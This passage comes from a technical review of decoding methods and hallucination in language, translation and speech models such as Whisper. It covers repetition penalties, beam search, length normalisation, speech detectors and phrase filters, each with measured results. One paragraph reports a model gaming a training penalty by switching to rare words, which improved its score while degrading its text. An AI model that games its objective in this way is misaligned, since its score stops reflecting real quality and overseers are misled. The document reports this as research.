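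Repetition partly inflates the coherence score, since beam search scored highest while repeating itself the most. But this can't fully explain the loss of coherence. Contrastive search, which also avoids random draws, was nearly as diverse as nucleus sampling and considerably more coherent, so a method can avoid loops without losing this much coherence. Human judges did prefer penalty decoding to every alternative they saw, including nucleus sampling by 76% to 24%, although they compared only 50 samples. Zhu and colleagues include one example in which penalty decoding gave more accurate information about the company DeepMind, but they say they ran no experiment on factual accuracy, so their results can't show that a penalty produces fewer fabrications than sampling does.

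Penalties can also cause omissions. The end-of-text token has not yet appeared in the text, so it keeps its full score while the penalty lowers the scores of common words. Zhu and colleagues found that a large penalty could make the model stop early, and they added a second adjustment to delay the ending. With the penalty alone, texts averaged 86 tokens, against 94 with greedy decoding, though some of that difference comes from greedy loops that ran to the length limit. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), which describes a Swedish language model, reports that text length varied more as the penalty rose, up to a point. Stopping early matters less in an open-ended story than in a summary or translation, where it leaves out part of the source.

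The penalty also doesn't apply to words in other languages, for the same reason. The Qwen team says that a presence penalty between 0 and 2 can reduce endless repetition in Qwen3, but that a high value may occasionally cause the model to mix languages and slightly reduce its performance. A presence penalty of 2 lowers the odds of a word that has already appeared, relative to one that hasn't, by a factor of about seven. That can be enough to make the model switch from an English word to its Chinese equivalent, though this error is easy to see.

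### Penalties during training

Training a model not to repeat itself can cause similar problems. In *Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, Fan, Ma and Li (2027) report that when they made a penalty for overused tokens part of the training objective, the model shifted to rare words. This was an easier way to reduce the penalty than learning to write without loops. The model's score on the penalised measure improved, but its text became more fragmented.

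Their solution keeps the penalty out of the training objective. It builds up a score adjustment that training can't alter, based on how often the model uses each token compared with how often that token occurs in the training text. To test it, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Wikipedia until its answers collapsed into near-identical templates, then continued training with and without the adjustment. At the last check, 7.3% of two-token sequences were repeats without the adjustment, compared with none with its strongest version.

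The test used only four prompts, with 128 tokens of output each, and one random seed. It measured repetition and variety but not accuracy. Having no repeated pairs isn't necessarily a good sign, since ordinary English reuses pairs such as "of the" within a few sentences.

*HAPO* (2025) tests another penalty applied in training. Its method rewards a reasoning model for correct, concise answers. When the researchers also subtracted points for repeated 3-grams, answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by roughly a further 5%, 8% and 9% on three sets of mathematics problems. They suspect that the penalty was too strong and that penalising longer sequences would have worked better. Mathematical working often has to restate an expression from the line above, so a rule against repeating three tokens probably penalises correct steps as well as loops.

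### Dysarthric speech

The largest improvement in a speech recogniser comes from Muller and Roberts (2026), *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, a study of adapting recognisers to people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or hard to control. In their first measurement, Whisper-small had a character error rate (the equivalent of word error rate for single characters) of 103.57% on Mandarin recordings. They used greedy decoding and allowed up to 200 tokens for clips that averaged 2.4 seconds, which left plenty of room for repetition loops.

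They then repeated the test with a ban on repeated 3-grams, beam search with five beams, and a limit on output length based on the length of the clip. The error rate fell by 26 points, to 77.57%. For the speaker with the worst results, it fell from 308% to 135%. Versions of Whisper that they had adapted to dysarthric speech improved by only 1.85 to 4.63 points, which fits their explanation that these versions had fewer loops to remove.

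Because the three changes were made at the same time, the study can't show how much the ban contributed. The length limit alone could account for much of the improvement. If a clip contains 10 characters of speech and the recogniser writes 40 wrong ones, that is 10 substitutions and 30 insertions, an error rate of 400%. Cutting the output to 10 wrong characters lowers the rate to 100%, the same as for an empty transcript.

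Some of the 26 points may still come from Whisper transcribing more speech correctly, since beam search can recover words that greedy decoding misses. Muller and Roberts don't divide the change into insertions, substitutions and deletions, so the error rates don't show whether this happened. They warn against a small fixed limit. The longest Mandarin clips are 18 seconds long, and a limit suited to short clips would have replaced inserted text with missing text.

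The correction is still valuable for research, because without it Whisper-small looked even worse on this speech than it was, and adapting the model seemed to help more than it did. But even without the loops, the error rate was 77.57%, so most of the transcript was still wrong.

### Exempting or rewarding repetition

One way to avoid penalising text that ought to repeat is to exempt it. DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads documents from images, exempts table markup from its n-gram ban. Every table cell needs the same opening and closing tags, so a ban that covered them could break a correct table. According to a reply in the forum thread *Speeding up vllm inference for Qwen2.5-VL*, vLLM may not offer an n-gram ban as a standard setting. The reply recommends that developers add their own code for one when reading documents. Writing their own code also lets them choose which text to exempt.

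A developer can exempt markup from the ban by listing the tags in advance, but cannot list every dose or surname that a document might contain. The contents of table cells therefore remain subject to the ban, and a column with a long run of zeros could still trigger it.

Transformers also has an inverse penalty, which raises the scores of tokens that appear in the prompt. Hugging Face presents it as a way to avoid hallucination in tasks such as summarisation. In the dose example, an inverse penalty of 1.2 raises the score of "50" from 4.0 to 4.8 and its probability from 73% to 86%. The penalty values below 1 that worked best for grammar correction apply the same idea.

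The inverse penalty raises the score of every token in the source, regardless of where that token belongs in the output. If the record also mentions 15 mg of another drug, the scores of "15" and "50" both rise, and the probability of "50" increases only to 77%. In Hugging Face's own demonstration, a small model given the words "Alice and Bob. The third member's name was" correctly continues "not mentioned." With the inverse penalty set to 1.2, it writes "Bob" and then repeats the whole sentence. The new answer is made up, even though every word of it comes from the prompt, and the setting has also brought back the repetition that ordinary penalties are meant to prevent.

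## Beam search and length controls

Beam search compares whole texts, whereas random sampling and penalties change how a model picks its next token. It uses no random draws and doesn't lower the score of words that have already appeared. Whether it makes the output more faithful depends on whether the model gives faithful texts higher probabilities than unfaithful ones.

### How the search works

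Suppose a system is translating the French sign *Chiens interdits* into two English tokens and keeps two candidates at each step.

1. For the first token, the model gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.5, "No" 0.4 and "The" 0.1. The search keeps "Dogs" and "No".
2. It extends each of them with every possible second token and multiplies the two probabilities.
3. It ranks all the resulting pairs together and keeps the best two.

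| First token | Second token | Probability of the pair | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (0.4) | dogs (0.9) | 0.36 | Yes |
| Dogs (0.5) | forbidden (0.4) | 0.20 | Yes |
| Dogs (0.5) | prohibited (0.35) | 0.175 | No |
| Dogs (0.5) | banned (0.25) | 0.125 | No |
| No (0.4) | pets (0.1) | 0.04 | No |

Greedy decoding picks "Dogs" at the first step and ends with "Dogs forbidden", to which the model assigns little more than half the probability of "No dogs". "Dogs forbidden" is less probable because three synonyms divide the probability after "Dogs", while nearly all of the probability after "No" goes to one word.

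For a longer text, the search repeats the last two steps, sets aside each candidate that reaches the end marker, and returns the best finished one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, says that two to five candidates are usually enough and that adding more tends to bring diminishing gains.

Beam search can also get a model out of a loop, though not reliably. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 still looped in more than a quarter of its texts with 16 beams. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) recommends five beams, but only if at least one candidate isn't repeating and the gap in probability between repeating and not repeating is limited.

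A candidate that leaves a repetition loop can fall far behind one that stays in it. If the model gives the loop's next token a probability of 99%, the candidate that leaves falls behind by a factor of 99. The looping candidate loses only 1% of its probability with each token, so it would take about 460 more tokens to lose its lead. The other candidate can still win by finishing first, whether or not it matches the source, because many programs stop searching once they have enough finished texts.

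### Length normalisation

Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so a search for the most probable text favours short ones. Developers correct for this by dividing the total log-probability by a power of the length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule in essentially this form, where *n* is the number of tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t$$

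With *α* = 0 there is no correction, and with *α* = 1 the score is the average log-probability. According to the guide, *α* is usually between 0.6 and 1.

In the harbour recording, engine noise follows the speech "The ferry leaves at nine. Bring a warm coat." Suppose the recogniser gives each word and full stop in the speech a probability of 50%. It gives the end marker 5% after "nine." and 70% after "coat." After "coat.", it also gives "Thank" 15%, then gives 95% to each remaining token of "Thank you for watching." and to the end marker that follows. The scores below are all negative, and the one closest to zero wins.

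| Candidate | Tokens | *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after "nine." | 7 | **−7.15** | −2.70 | −1.02 |
| Stops after "coat." (correct) | 12 | −7.98 | **−2.30** | −0.67 |
| Adds "Thank you for watching." | 17 | −9.78 | −2.37 | **−0.58** |

Without length correction, the search leaves out the second sentence, while full correction makes it add a sentence that nobody said, because the nearly certain tokens of the stock phrase raise the average log-probability. The correct transcript scores highest only when *α* is between about 0.2 and 0.58, just below the usual range. OpenAI's code for Whisper ranks finished beams by average log-probability, as in the last column.

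Greedy decoding would have produced the correct transcript here, since the correct token is the most probable at every step. Beam search can keep the unlikely first word of the stock phrase long enough to reach the highly probable words that follow it.

### Minimum and maximum lengths

A minimum length sets the end marker's score to minus infinity until the text has enough tokens. The ferry announcement has 11 tokens, so a minimum of 20 would force the recogniser to write at least nine more, however strongly it predicted that the speech had ended. The extra tokens could be repeated or invented. A minimum suits summaries of long articles better, because there is usually more to include, but it is still risky if some of the articles are only a few lines long.

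A maximum length stops generation after a fixed number of tokens. It limits the damage from a loop but doesn't recover the text the loop replaced, and it can cut off good text. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) notes that with a hard limit, models can solve only the problems whose full answers fit within it. Scaling the limit to the length of the recording, as Muller and Roberts did, reduces the risk of cutting off good text.

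More complex stopping rules can do the same damage. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) tested a rule for making chatbots less wordy on 330 questions and three models. Without safeguards, the rule reduced output by 32.6% but left 59.3% of answers structurally incomplete. One answer that was supposed to give five examples stopped in the middle of the third, after 390 tokens. With safeguards, the method gave all five in 421 tokens. The ordinary answer took 618, so most of the saving in this case didn't require cutting the answer short.

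Beam search without length normalisation tends to end a transcript or translation too early but neatly, for example after the first of two sentences. Readers are much less likely to notice this kind of omission than a text that stops in mid-sentence, which they can usually see.

### Speech surrounded by noise

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested wider beams on recordings with long stretches of noise. They started with 80 speech clips, averaging about 10 seconds, that Whisper large-v3 transcribed correctly. They added 1 to 30 seconds of non-speech sound before the speech, after it, or both. They fixed the temperature at 0, so Whisper made no retries.

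They counted a transcript as a failure if it looped or contained a phrase from a list of stock inventions, such as "thanks for watching". The list came from Whisper's output on some 300,000 files with no speech in them. These are the results when the added sound did not overlap the speech:

| Beams | Files with a detected failure | Files with a loop | Files with a listed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
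| 1 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 17.1% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Barański and colleagues report loops and phrases as shares of the detected failures. The last two columns convert those figures to shares of all files. Some transcripts contain both a loop and a phrase, so the two columns add up to slightly more than the total.

Five beams produced the same number of loops as one beam, but three times as many stock phrases. A developer who monitored only repetition would have seen no change. One would expect this pattern from the length example, although the researchers don't offer an explanation.

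The true increase in inventions may be smaller or larger than the table shows, because the detector recognises only listed phrases. The list leaves out "thank you" because people say it often, though it made up about a quarter of Whisper's hallucinations on non-speech audio. Wider beams may also have replaced unusual inventions, which the detector misses, with common ones that it catches. False alarms are less of a concern, since the detector found no failures in the original clips.

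When the added sound also overlapped the speech, the failure rate rose from 20.3% with one beam to 28.3% with three and 37.4% with five. If the last figure is right, loops increased too, from about 16% to 21% of files. But that figure is the only result in the comparison where the two conditions differ by more than about a point, so it may be an error.

These recordings were much harder than most. With a single beam, Whisper failed on 0.3% of files with one-second additions and 44.5% of those with 30-second additions. Failures became much more common once a file exceeded the 30 seconds that Whisper processes at a time.

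The researchers report no word error rates for the wider beams. In OpenAI's benchmark, beam search lowered the error rate on most ordinary speech datasets, so it may help while someone is talking but do harm when they stop. It is also unclear how wider beams interact with retries. Zolkepli has designed a test of 34 combinations of beam width, retries and penalties but has not yet run it.

### Translation outside the training domain

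Translation systems show a similar problem when the text is unlike their training data. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on legal texts, IT documents, subtitles and a translation of the Koran. Two native German speakers judged the output, counting a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

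One German source sentence means roughly "So do not listen to the deniers," but the model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines," the kind of warning found in medicine leaflets. A reader who knew no German would have no reason to doubt the translation.

Only 1–2% of translations of medical text were hallucinations, but on the other texts the rate was far higher and rose with beam width. The table gives the rate for the two models trained with label smoothing, which penalizes a model for assigning too much probability to any one token. BLEU, in brackets, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

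| Training | 1 beam | 4 beams | 50 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% (10.6) | 33% (11.2) | 39% (9.4) |
| With minimum risk training | 24% (11.3) | 26% (12.0) | 32% (10.9) |

The evaluators judged 200 translations from each model at one and 50 beams, so each rate has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. The increase from 27% to 39% is unlikely to be due to chance, and all four models in the study showed the same trend.

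BLEU rose between one and four beams even though hallucinations became more common, probably because four beams improved the translations that stayed related to the source. A developer who chose the beam width by BLEU alone would have picked a setting that produced more hallucinations than greedy decoding.

### How a wrong opening survives

To explain the increase, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities their model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The model clearly favoured the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, the two had similar probabilities, even though the random sentence was unrelated to the source.

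Suppose a correct translation has five tokens. The model gives the first token a probability of 50% and, because the subject is unfamiliar, each of the others 30%. It gives the first token of a stock sentence from a medicine leaflet 2% and each later token 70%.

$$0.5 \times 0.3^4 \approx 0.0041 \qquad\qquad 0.02 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.0048$$

The leaflet sentence is the more probable of the two. A narrow beam is still likely to drop it, because several other openings will have probabilities above 2%. A beam of 50 can keep the unlikely opening, and the later words do little to lower the sentence's score.

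Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much of each prediction came from the source sentence and how much from the translation so far. When they replaced the start of a translation with unrelated text, even a single token, the source's share fell sharply. A wrong first word can therefore make an English–French model rely mostly on its own output.

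The source's share also fell sharply at the end marker, so when the model stops depends much more than usual on what it has already written. This could help explain both early endings and text that continues after the source has run out, though the researchers didn't test either.

In ordinary training, the text so far is always correct, so the model gets no examples of how to continue after its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Minimum risk training reduces it by having the model write several complete translations of each sentence and scoring them against a human one. It then minimises the expected error, or risk:

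$$\text{risk} = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\Delta(y)$$

Here *P* is the probability of a candidate *y*, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 1, and *Δ* is its error. If one candidate has a probability of 0.6 and an error of 0.9, and the other has a probability of 0.4 and an error of 0.2, the risk is 0.62. Swapping their probabilities lowers it to 0.48, so training shifts probability towards the better translation.

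After this training, the model's probabilities distinguished correct translations from random sentences more clearly in the later steps. Voita and colleagues likewise found that the training made predictions depend more on the source after an unrelated opening. In at least one case, the error also became easier to see, as the sentence about deniers became "Do not apply to dleugner", an obviously bad translation.

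Minimum risk training reduced the effect of wide beams but did not remove it. With 50 beams, the retrained model still hallucinated more often than the ordinary model did with greedy decoding. Switching the ordinary model from four beams to greedy decoding lowered its hallucination rate by six points, almost as much as retraining did at four beams, though retraining also improved BLEU.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed that minimum risk training protects translation quality from wide beams. When they adapted a model to a new domain, widening the beam from five to 50 lowered the original model's score by 0.25 BLEU points but did not lower the score of the version with minimum risk training. They did not count hallucinations.

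### Summaries of news articles

Beam search can make summaries considerably more faithful. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared three decoding methods on two collections of news articles, CNN/DM and XSum. They used BART, a 406-million-parameter model, with a separate version trained for each collection. They evaluated the summaries with FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a summary agrees with its article, and with human ratings, for which three people checked each of 200 summaries per method and collection.

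| Collection and measure | Greedy | Beam search (10 beams) | Nucleus sampling (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, FactCC | 69.61 | 84.23 | 54.05 |
| CNN/DM, no factual error (human ratings) | 92.5% | 98.0% | 81.5% |
| XSum, FactCC | 23.53 | 22.97 | 21.04 |
| XSum, no factual error (human ratings) | 45.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% |

On CNN/DM, beam search was the most faithful method and nucleus sampling the least. FactCC scores rose steadily with beam width, from 76.00 with two beams to 84.23 with ten. The methods ranked in the same order in human ratings, but beam search led greedy decoding by 5.5 points, compared with almost 15 on FactCC.

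A summary could avoid errors by including less, which a measure of faithfulness alone would not reveal. Wan and colleagues therefore also asked people which summaries were the most and least informative. On CNN/DM, beam search did better than greedy decoding on informativeness too, so it doesn't seem to have gained accuracy by leaving out the main points.

On XSum, beam search had no clear advantage over greedy decoding. FactCC and the human raters slightly favoured greedy decoding, while three other automatic measures of faithfulness slightly favoured beam search. The training data is a likely reason. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that more than 70% of the reference summaries contain hallucinations. A model trained on them learns to give unsupported details high probability, so searching for the most probable summary does little to avoid them.

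### Choosing candidates by faithfulness

Beam search produces several finished texts and normally keeps only the most probable one. Wan and colleagues found that as the beam widened, the most faithful candidate summary improved considerably in faithfulness, while the most probable one improved only slightly. Probability was therefore a poor way to choose among the candidates.

They tried reranking, which works as follows:

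1. Generate ten summaries with beam search.
2. Score each against the article with four automatic measures of faithfulness.
3. Combine the four scores, using weights fitted to human judgements.
4. Return the summary with the highest combined score.

On XSum, reranking raised the FactCC score from 22.97 to 40.11, but FactCC was one of the four measures used to choose the summaries, so some of that gain was guaranteed. Human ratings are a fairer test. By that measure, the share of summaries without errors rose from 43.5% to 49.5%, a difference of 12 summaries out of 200, which is encouraging but could partly be chance. On CNN/DM, where 98% of summaries were already free of errors, the share rose by half a percentage point.

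Reranking can't help if all ten candidates are wrong. A second method, lookahead, uses the faithfulness score in choosing each token. For each of the most likely next tokens, it completes the summary greedily and scores the result against the article. This raised the share of error-free XSum summaries to 56.5%, and people also found them the most informative. Lookahead takes about 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding.

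Unlike the other fallbacks described so far, both methods check candidates against the source. A reranker that compared text with audio could reject "thank you for watching" as a transcript of engine noise. It would still need a reliable way to compare the two, and most measures built for summaries require a written source.

### When a wider search helps

One explanation for these results is that a wider search helps when the model's more probable outputs are also more faithful to the source, and does harm when they aren't. On CNN/DM, the most probable summary is usually faithful, so finding it helps. On XSum, the probabilities also reflect unsupported details in the training data, and wider beams help little. When the input is engine noise or unfamiliar German, a stock phrase can be more probable than the correct output, so a wider search is more likely to return the stock phrase.

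Recent work on language models supports the general principle. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, point out that when the scores are noisy, the top candidate is often one whose score happens to be too high. The more candidates a search compares, the larger this error becomes. They show that the widest useful beam grows exponentially with

$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

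where *Δ* is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect paths and *σ* is the noise in the scores. A slightly better score can therefore justify a much wider search. In tests on nearly 6,000 reasoning questions with three 7-billion-parameter models, ranking candidates by the model's own probabilities gave no benefit at any width. With the same search and models, a separate scorer trained to judge reasoning steps made much wider beams useful.

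Higher probability doesn't guarantee better translations either. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a large translation model. Beam search with seven beams always found more probable translations than greedy decoding, but only about half of the languages benefited from a beam that wide. They measured overlap with human translations and did not count hallucinations.

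Beam search seems to make a chatbot more faithful when it is given the relevant facts. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, gave Meta's open model Llama 2 a passage of background knowledge for conversation. On one set of dialogues, beam search scored 89.3 for faithfulness with an automatic judge, greedy decoding 86.9 and nucleus sampling 79.7, the same order as on CNN/DM. Beam search scored lower than greedy decoding for creativity, 25.6 against 30.0, and Yang and colleagues note that models given a passage tend to copy from it.

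Another explanation for these gains is that beam search may improve faithfulness mainly by making models copy longer stretches of the source. Copying is safe in a summary or a grounded answer but impossible in translation or when transcribing engine noise. The two explanations overlap, because a model that gives copied text a high probability also has probabilities that track the source.

Other tests found small or mixed effects. *CLOSE* (2026) reports that five beams raised the share of image captions mentioning an object that wasn't there from 50.0% to 53.8% in a 7-billion-parameter model, a difference of about 19 captions out of 500. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested whether Cohere's Command R model answered in the language the user requested. Wider beams reduced stray words from other languages but led to more answers with whole lines in the wrong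 language. When users requested non-Indo-European languages, the share of answers without such lines fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with ten beams.

A direct test would measure how closely the candidates' probabilities follow their faithfulness for each input, then check whether this predicts the effect of a wider beam. Researchers could do this with Whisper by adding noise to the same speech in small steps, saving every candidate, and having people compare each one with the audio. If the explanation is right, wider beams should help on the clearest recordings and begin to do harm at roughly the noise level where invented phrases become more probable than the speaker's words. Repeating the test with different values of *α* would show how much of the harm comes from length normalisation, which developers can change without retraining the model.

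## Deleting suspect output and training models to stay silent

Retries, penalties and wider beams all replace one text with another. Developers can also remove suspect text or prevent it, by cutting noise from the audio before Whisper transcribes it, deleting suspicious words from the transcript afterwards, or retraining the model to write nothing when nobody is speaking. These methods suit engine noise well, because the correct transcript of engine noise is empty. But they may also delete speech, and the transcript won't show where a sentence is missing.

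### Speech detectors

A voice activity detector is a small model that estimates, moment by moment, whether a recording contains speech. *WhisperX* describes a pipeline that puts one in front of Whisper:

1. The detector gives each moment of the recording a score between 0 and 1.
2. A speech segment starts when the score rises above 0.767 and ends when it falls below 0.377.
3. The program drops segments shorter than about 0.14 seconds.
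4. It cuts segments longer than 30 seconds where the score is lowest, and joins short neighbours into chunks of up to 30 seconds.
5. Whisper transcribes each chunk without the text of earlier ones.

In the harbour recording, the engine noise should score low, so Whisper never receives it and can't transcribe it as "thank you for watching". But suppose the woman pauses after "The ferry leaves at nine" and says "Bring a warm coat" more quietly, with scores that peak at 0.7. The pause ends the first segment, and 0.7 is too low to start another, so the transcript contains only her first sentence.

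The detector lowered Whisper's word error rate from 10.5% to 9.7% on TED talks and from 12.5% to 11.8% on a set of online videos. Repeated five-word sequences fell from 221 to 189 on the talks and from 131 to 75 on the videos. *WhisperX* gives no figure for missing words, but insertions fell by 1.0 point on both collections, more than the total error rate did. Substitutions and omissions together must therefore have risen by 0.2 to 0.3 points, though rounding could explain most of that rise. On clear recordings like these, the detector seems to remove invented words with little increase in other errors.

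### Quiet speech

The losses can be large when people whisper. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested dictation systems on 16 whispered messages from one speaker in *Beyond Word Error Rate*. A copy of Whisper that received all the audio had a word error rate of 10.1%, compared with 51.4% for a copy that received only what the Silero detector classified as speech.

They repeated the test with 107 speakers who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. With the detector, 39.1% of the whispered words were missing, compared with 10.4% without it. On normal speech, the copy with the detector was slightly more accurate, so a developer who tested only ordinary recordings would not have found the problem.

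The two copies ran on separate set-ups, which may account for some of the gap. Mansoor and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, by relaxing the speech detection in front of it and changing nothing else. The share of words missing from the 16 whispered messages fell from 32.2% to 5.7%, so the default setting had caused most of the omissions. The error rate on ordinary speech didn't rise, and the system still wrote nothing on silence.

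It is hard to know how strict a speech detector should be. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) reports that three detectors estimated the share of speech in the same real-world recordings at 8.5%, 12.9% and 20.0%. Nobody had labelled the speech by hand, so it is unclear which estimate was closest. Whisper's transcripts couldn't show this either, since Whisper wrote words for 94.9% of the 138 windows in which none of the three detectors found speech.

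Detectors also let noise through. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy of 61% for Silero on a collection of environmental sounds, so nearly 40% of such clips could still reach the recogniser. A stricter setting would stop more of them but would also remove more quiet speech.

### Skipping silences

Whisper has an option to skip silences longer than a chosen number of seconds. It can also omit quiet speech, such as a soft reply, in a stretch that the program treats as silent. Barański and colleagues tried four settings on their speech clips padded with noise. The table shows their results, converted to shares of all files, for noise that didn't overlap the speech.

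| Silences skipped | Files with a detected failure | Files with a loop | Files with a listed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| Over 1 second | 17.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| Over 5 seconds | 16.3% | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Over 10 seconds | 15.6% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| Over 20 seconds | 14.7% | 10.9% | 4.2% |

Loops fell by about 30% at every setting. At the one-second setting, however, stock phrases increased by more than half, so the model may have replaced some loops with invented text. The researchers do not explain the increase.

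### Removing loops and known phrases

A program can also clean up the finished transcript. To collapse a loop, it keeps the first copy of a repeated phrase and deletes the rest. This takes little compute and makes the text readable, but it doesn't recover any speech that the loop replaced, and if the model invented the phrase, one copy remains. It can also delete real repetition. A rule that collapses every immediate repeat would turn the "five five five" in a phone number into a single "five".

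A phrase filter deletes text that matches a list of phrases the model often invents. Barański and colleagues listed a phrase only if Whisper had produced it more than four times on non-speech audio and a separate language model gave it a log-probability below −10, a sign that it is rare in ordinary English. The list therefore includes "Thanks for watching", which scored −13.32, but not "Thank you", which scored −9.22.

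Video presenters do say "thanks for watching", so a filter based only on text would delete real speech. The researchers therefore suggest tailoring the list of phrases to delete to the job. A program that transcribes doctors, for example, can safely delete anything that starts with "subtitles by". In their tests, they also checked each suspected phrase against the audio with a second model, which estimates how long each speech sound lasted and how well it fits the recording. An implausible length or a poor fit confirms that the phrase was invented.

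Lists also miss invented text that isn't on them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* built a list from one sound collection and applied it to others. On city noises, the list lowered the share of clips with invented text only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

A longer list catches more invented text but risks deleting more real speech. Zolkepli merged several public lists into one of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. It matched 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's output on real recordings without speech, but also roughly 18% to 22% of outputs on recordings with speech. Some of the matches on speech may also be invented text, because he had collected recordings on which recognisers failed. He concludes that such a list works only when the developer already knows that nobody is speaking.

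### The filters compared

Barański and colleagues compared these methods on a new set of padded clips. These are the results when the noise didn't overlap the speech:

| Method | Files with a detected failure | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Skipping silences over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| Loop and phrase removal | 0.0% | 17.1% |
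| Silero speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Silero, then loop and phrase removal | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The untreated transcripts contained more errors than there were spoken words because loops added so much text. Skipping silences left more failed files than the WebRTC detector did, but the error rate was much lower, so it probably removed or shortened the longest loops.

Loop and phrase removal has a 0.0% failure rate by definition, since the filter deletes exactly what the failure detector looks for. The word error rate is a fairer test, and it was 17.1% because many errors remained, such as invented phrases missing from the filter's list or speech that a loop had replaced. Silero did better because it removed the noise before Whisper could produce text for it. It also shortened the files, and Whisper fails far more often on files longer than 30 seconds.

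However, the filters were unlikely to delete much real speech in this test. Whisper had transcribed every clip correctly before the researchers added noise, so the clips are unlikely to include whispered or mumbled speech. They were short recordings by volunteers, which probably contain few stock phrases or long repetitions that a filter would delete by mistake. The filters removed a great deal of invented text, but the results don't separate omissions from other errors, and they give little indication of how much real speech the same filters would delete from a phone call or a hospital interview.

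The test also did not include retries. Retrying and deleting seem to suit different failures. If Whisper loops while someone is speaking, a retry may recover the words, but deletion cannot. If it loops over engine noise, a retry may invent different text, whereas deletion correctly leaves the transcript empty. A system that always deletes will therefore replace some invented text with omissions. The captioning system at Warner Bros. Discovery avoids this by keeping the original text when repair fails.

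### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers have also tried to stop bad output inside the decoder. On 102 loop-prone recordings, Glazer and colleagues found that intervening on just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, head 13 in layer 18, suppressed 78.1% of the loops.

They counted a recording as a success when the repetition stopped, and didn't measure whether Whisper then wrote the speaker's words, made-up text or nothing. They write that developers could adjust these components "without degrading core performance", but they report no error rate for the changed model on either the loop-prone recordings or ordinary speech. The recordings came from a public collection with correct transcripts, so they could easily have checked this.

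*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* describes an intervention whose drawbacks are more clearly documented. The researchers compared the decoder's activity on noise that made Whisper write text with its activity on noise that didn't. They removed the main differences from one layer during transcription. This raises the no-speech probability, so Whisper's existing threshold discards more audio windows.

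They tested it on three collections of non-speech sound and on audiobook recordings. The paired figures are for the clearer and the harder audiobook recordings.

| Method | Non-speech clips with text | Speech clips discarded | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 47.2% | 0.04% and 0% | 4.1% and 5.9% |
| Phrase list | 44.1% | – | – |
| WhisperX's speech detector | 5.2% | 0% and 0% | 2.7% and 4.7% |
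| Intervention on doubtful clips only | 4.1% | 2.9% and 1.4% | 6.2% and 6.6% |
| Intervention on every clip | 0.9% | 10.5% and 11.5% | 13.0% and 13.1% |

Applying the intervention to every clip almost eliminated invented text but discarded more than a tenth of the speech clips. Limiting it to clips with an initial no-speech probability of at least 5% saved most of those speech clips. Compared with this restricted version, the separate speech detector did almost as well on noise and better on speech. However, audiobook readers speak clearly, and the results for whispering suggest that the detector's perfect score wouldn't hold everywhere. The researchers recommend marking doubtful segments for review instead of permanently discarding them.

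### Training on silence alone

Wang and colleagues tried retraining Whisper to output nothing when the audio contains no speech. They first disabled attention heads in its decoder to see which ones contributed to hallucinations. Each layer has 20 self-attention heads, and the heads in three of the 20 positions accounted for more than 75% of the hallucinations on city noises. They then trained only those heads on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. For comparison, they also trained the whole decoder on the same audio.

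| Version of large-v3 | City noises with text | Word error rate on clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Three head positions disabled | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Three head positions trained, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder trained, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% |

The last version had an almost perfect score on noise, but it had evidently learned to write nothing. Training only a few heads limited the damage, and five passes through the data gave a good balance. Further training raised the error rate on speech more and more steeply.

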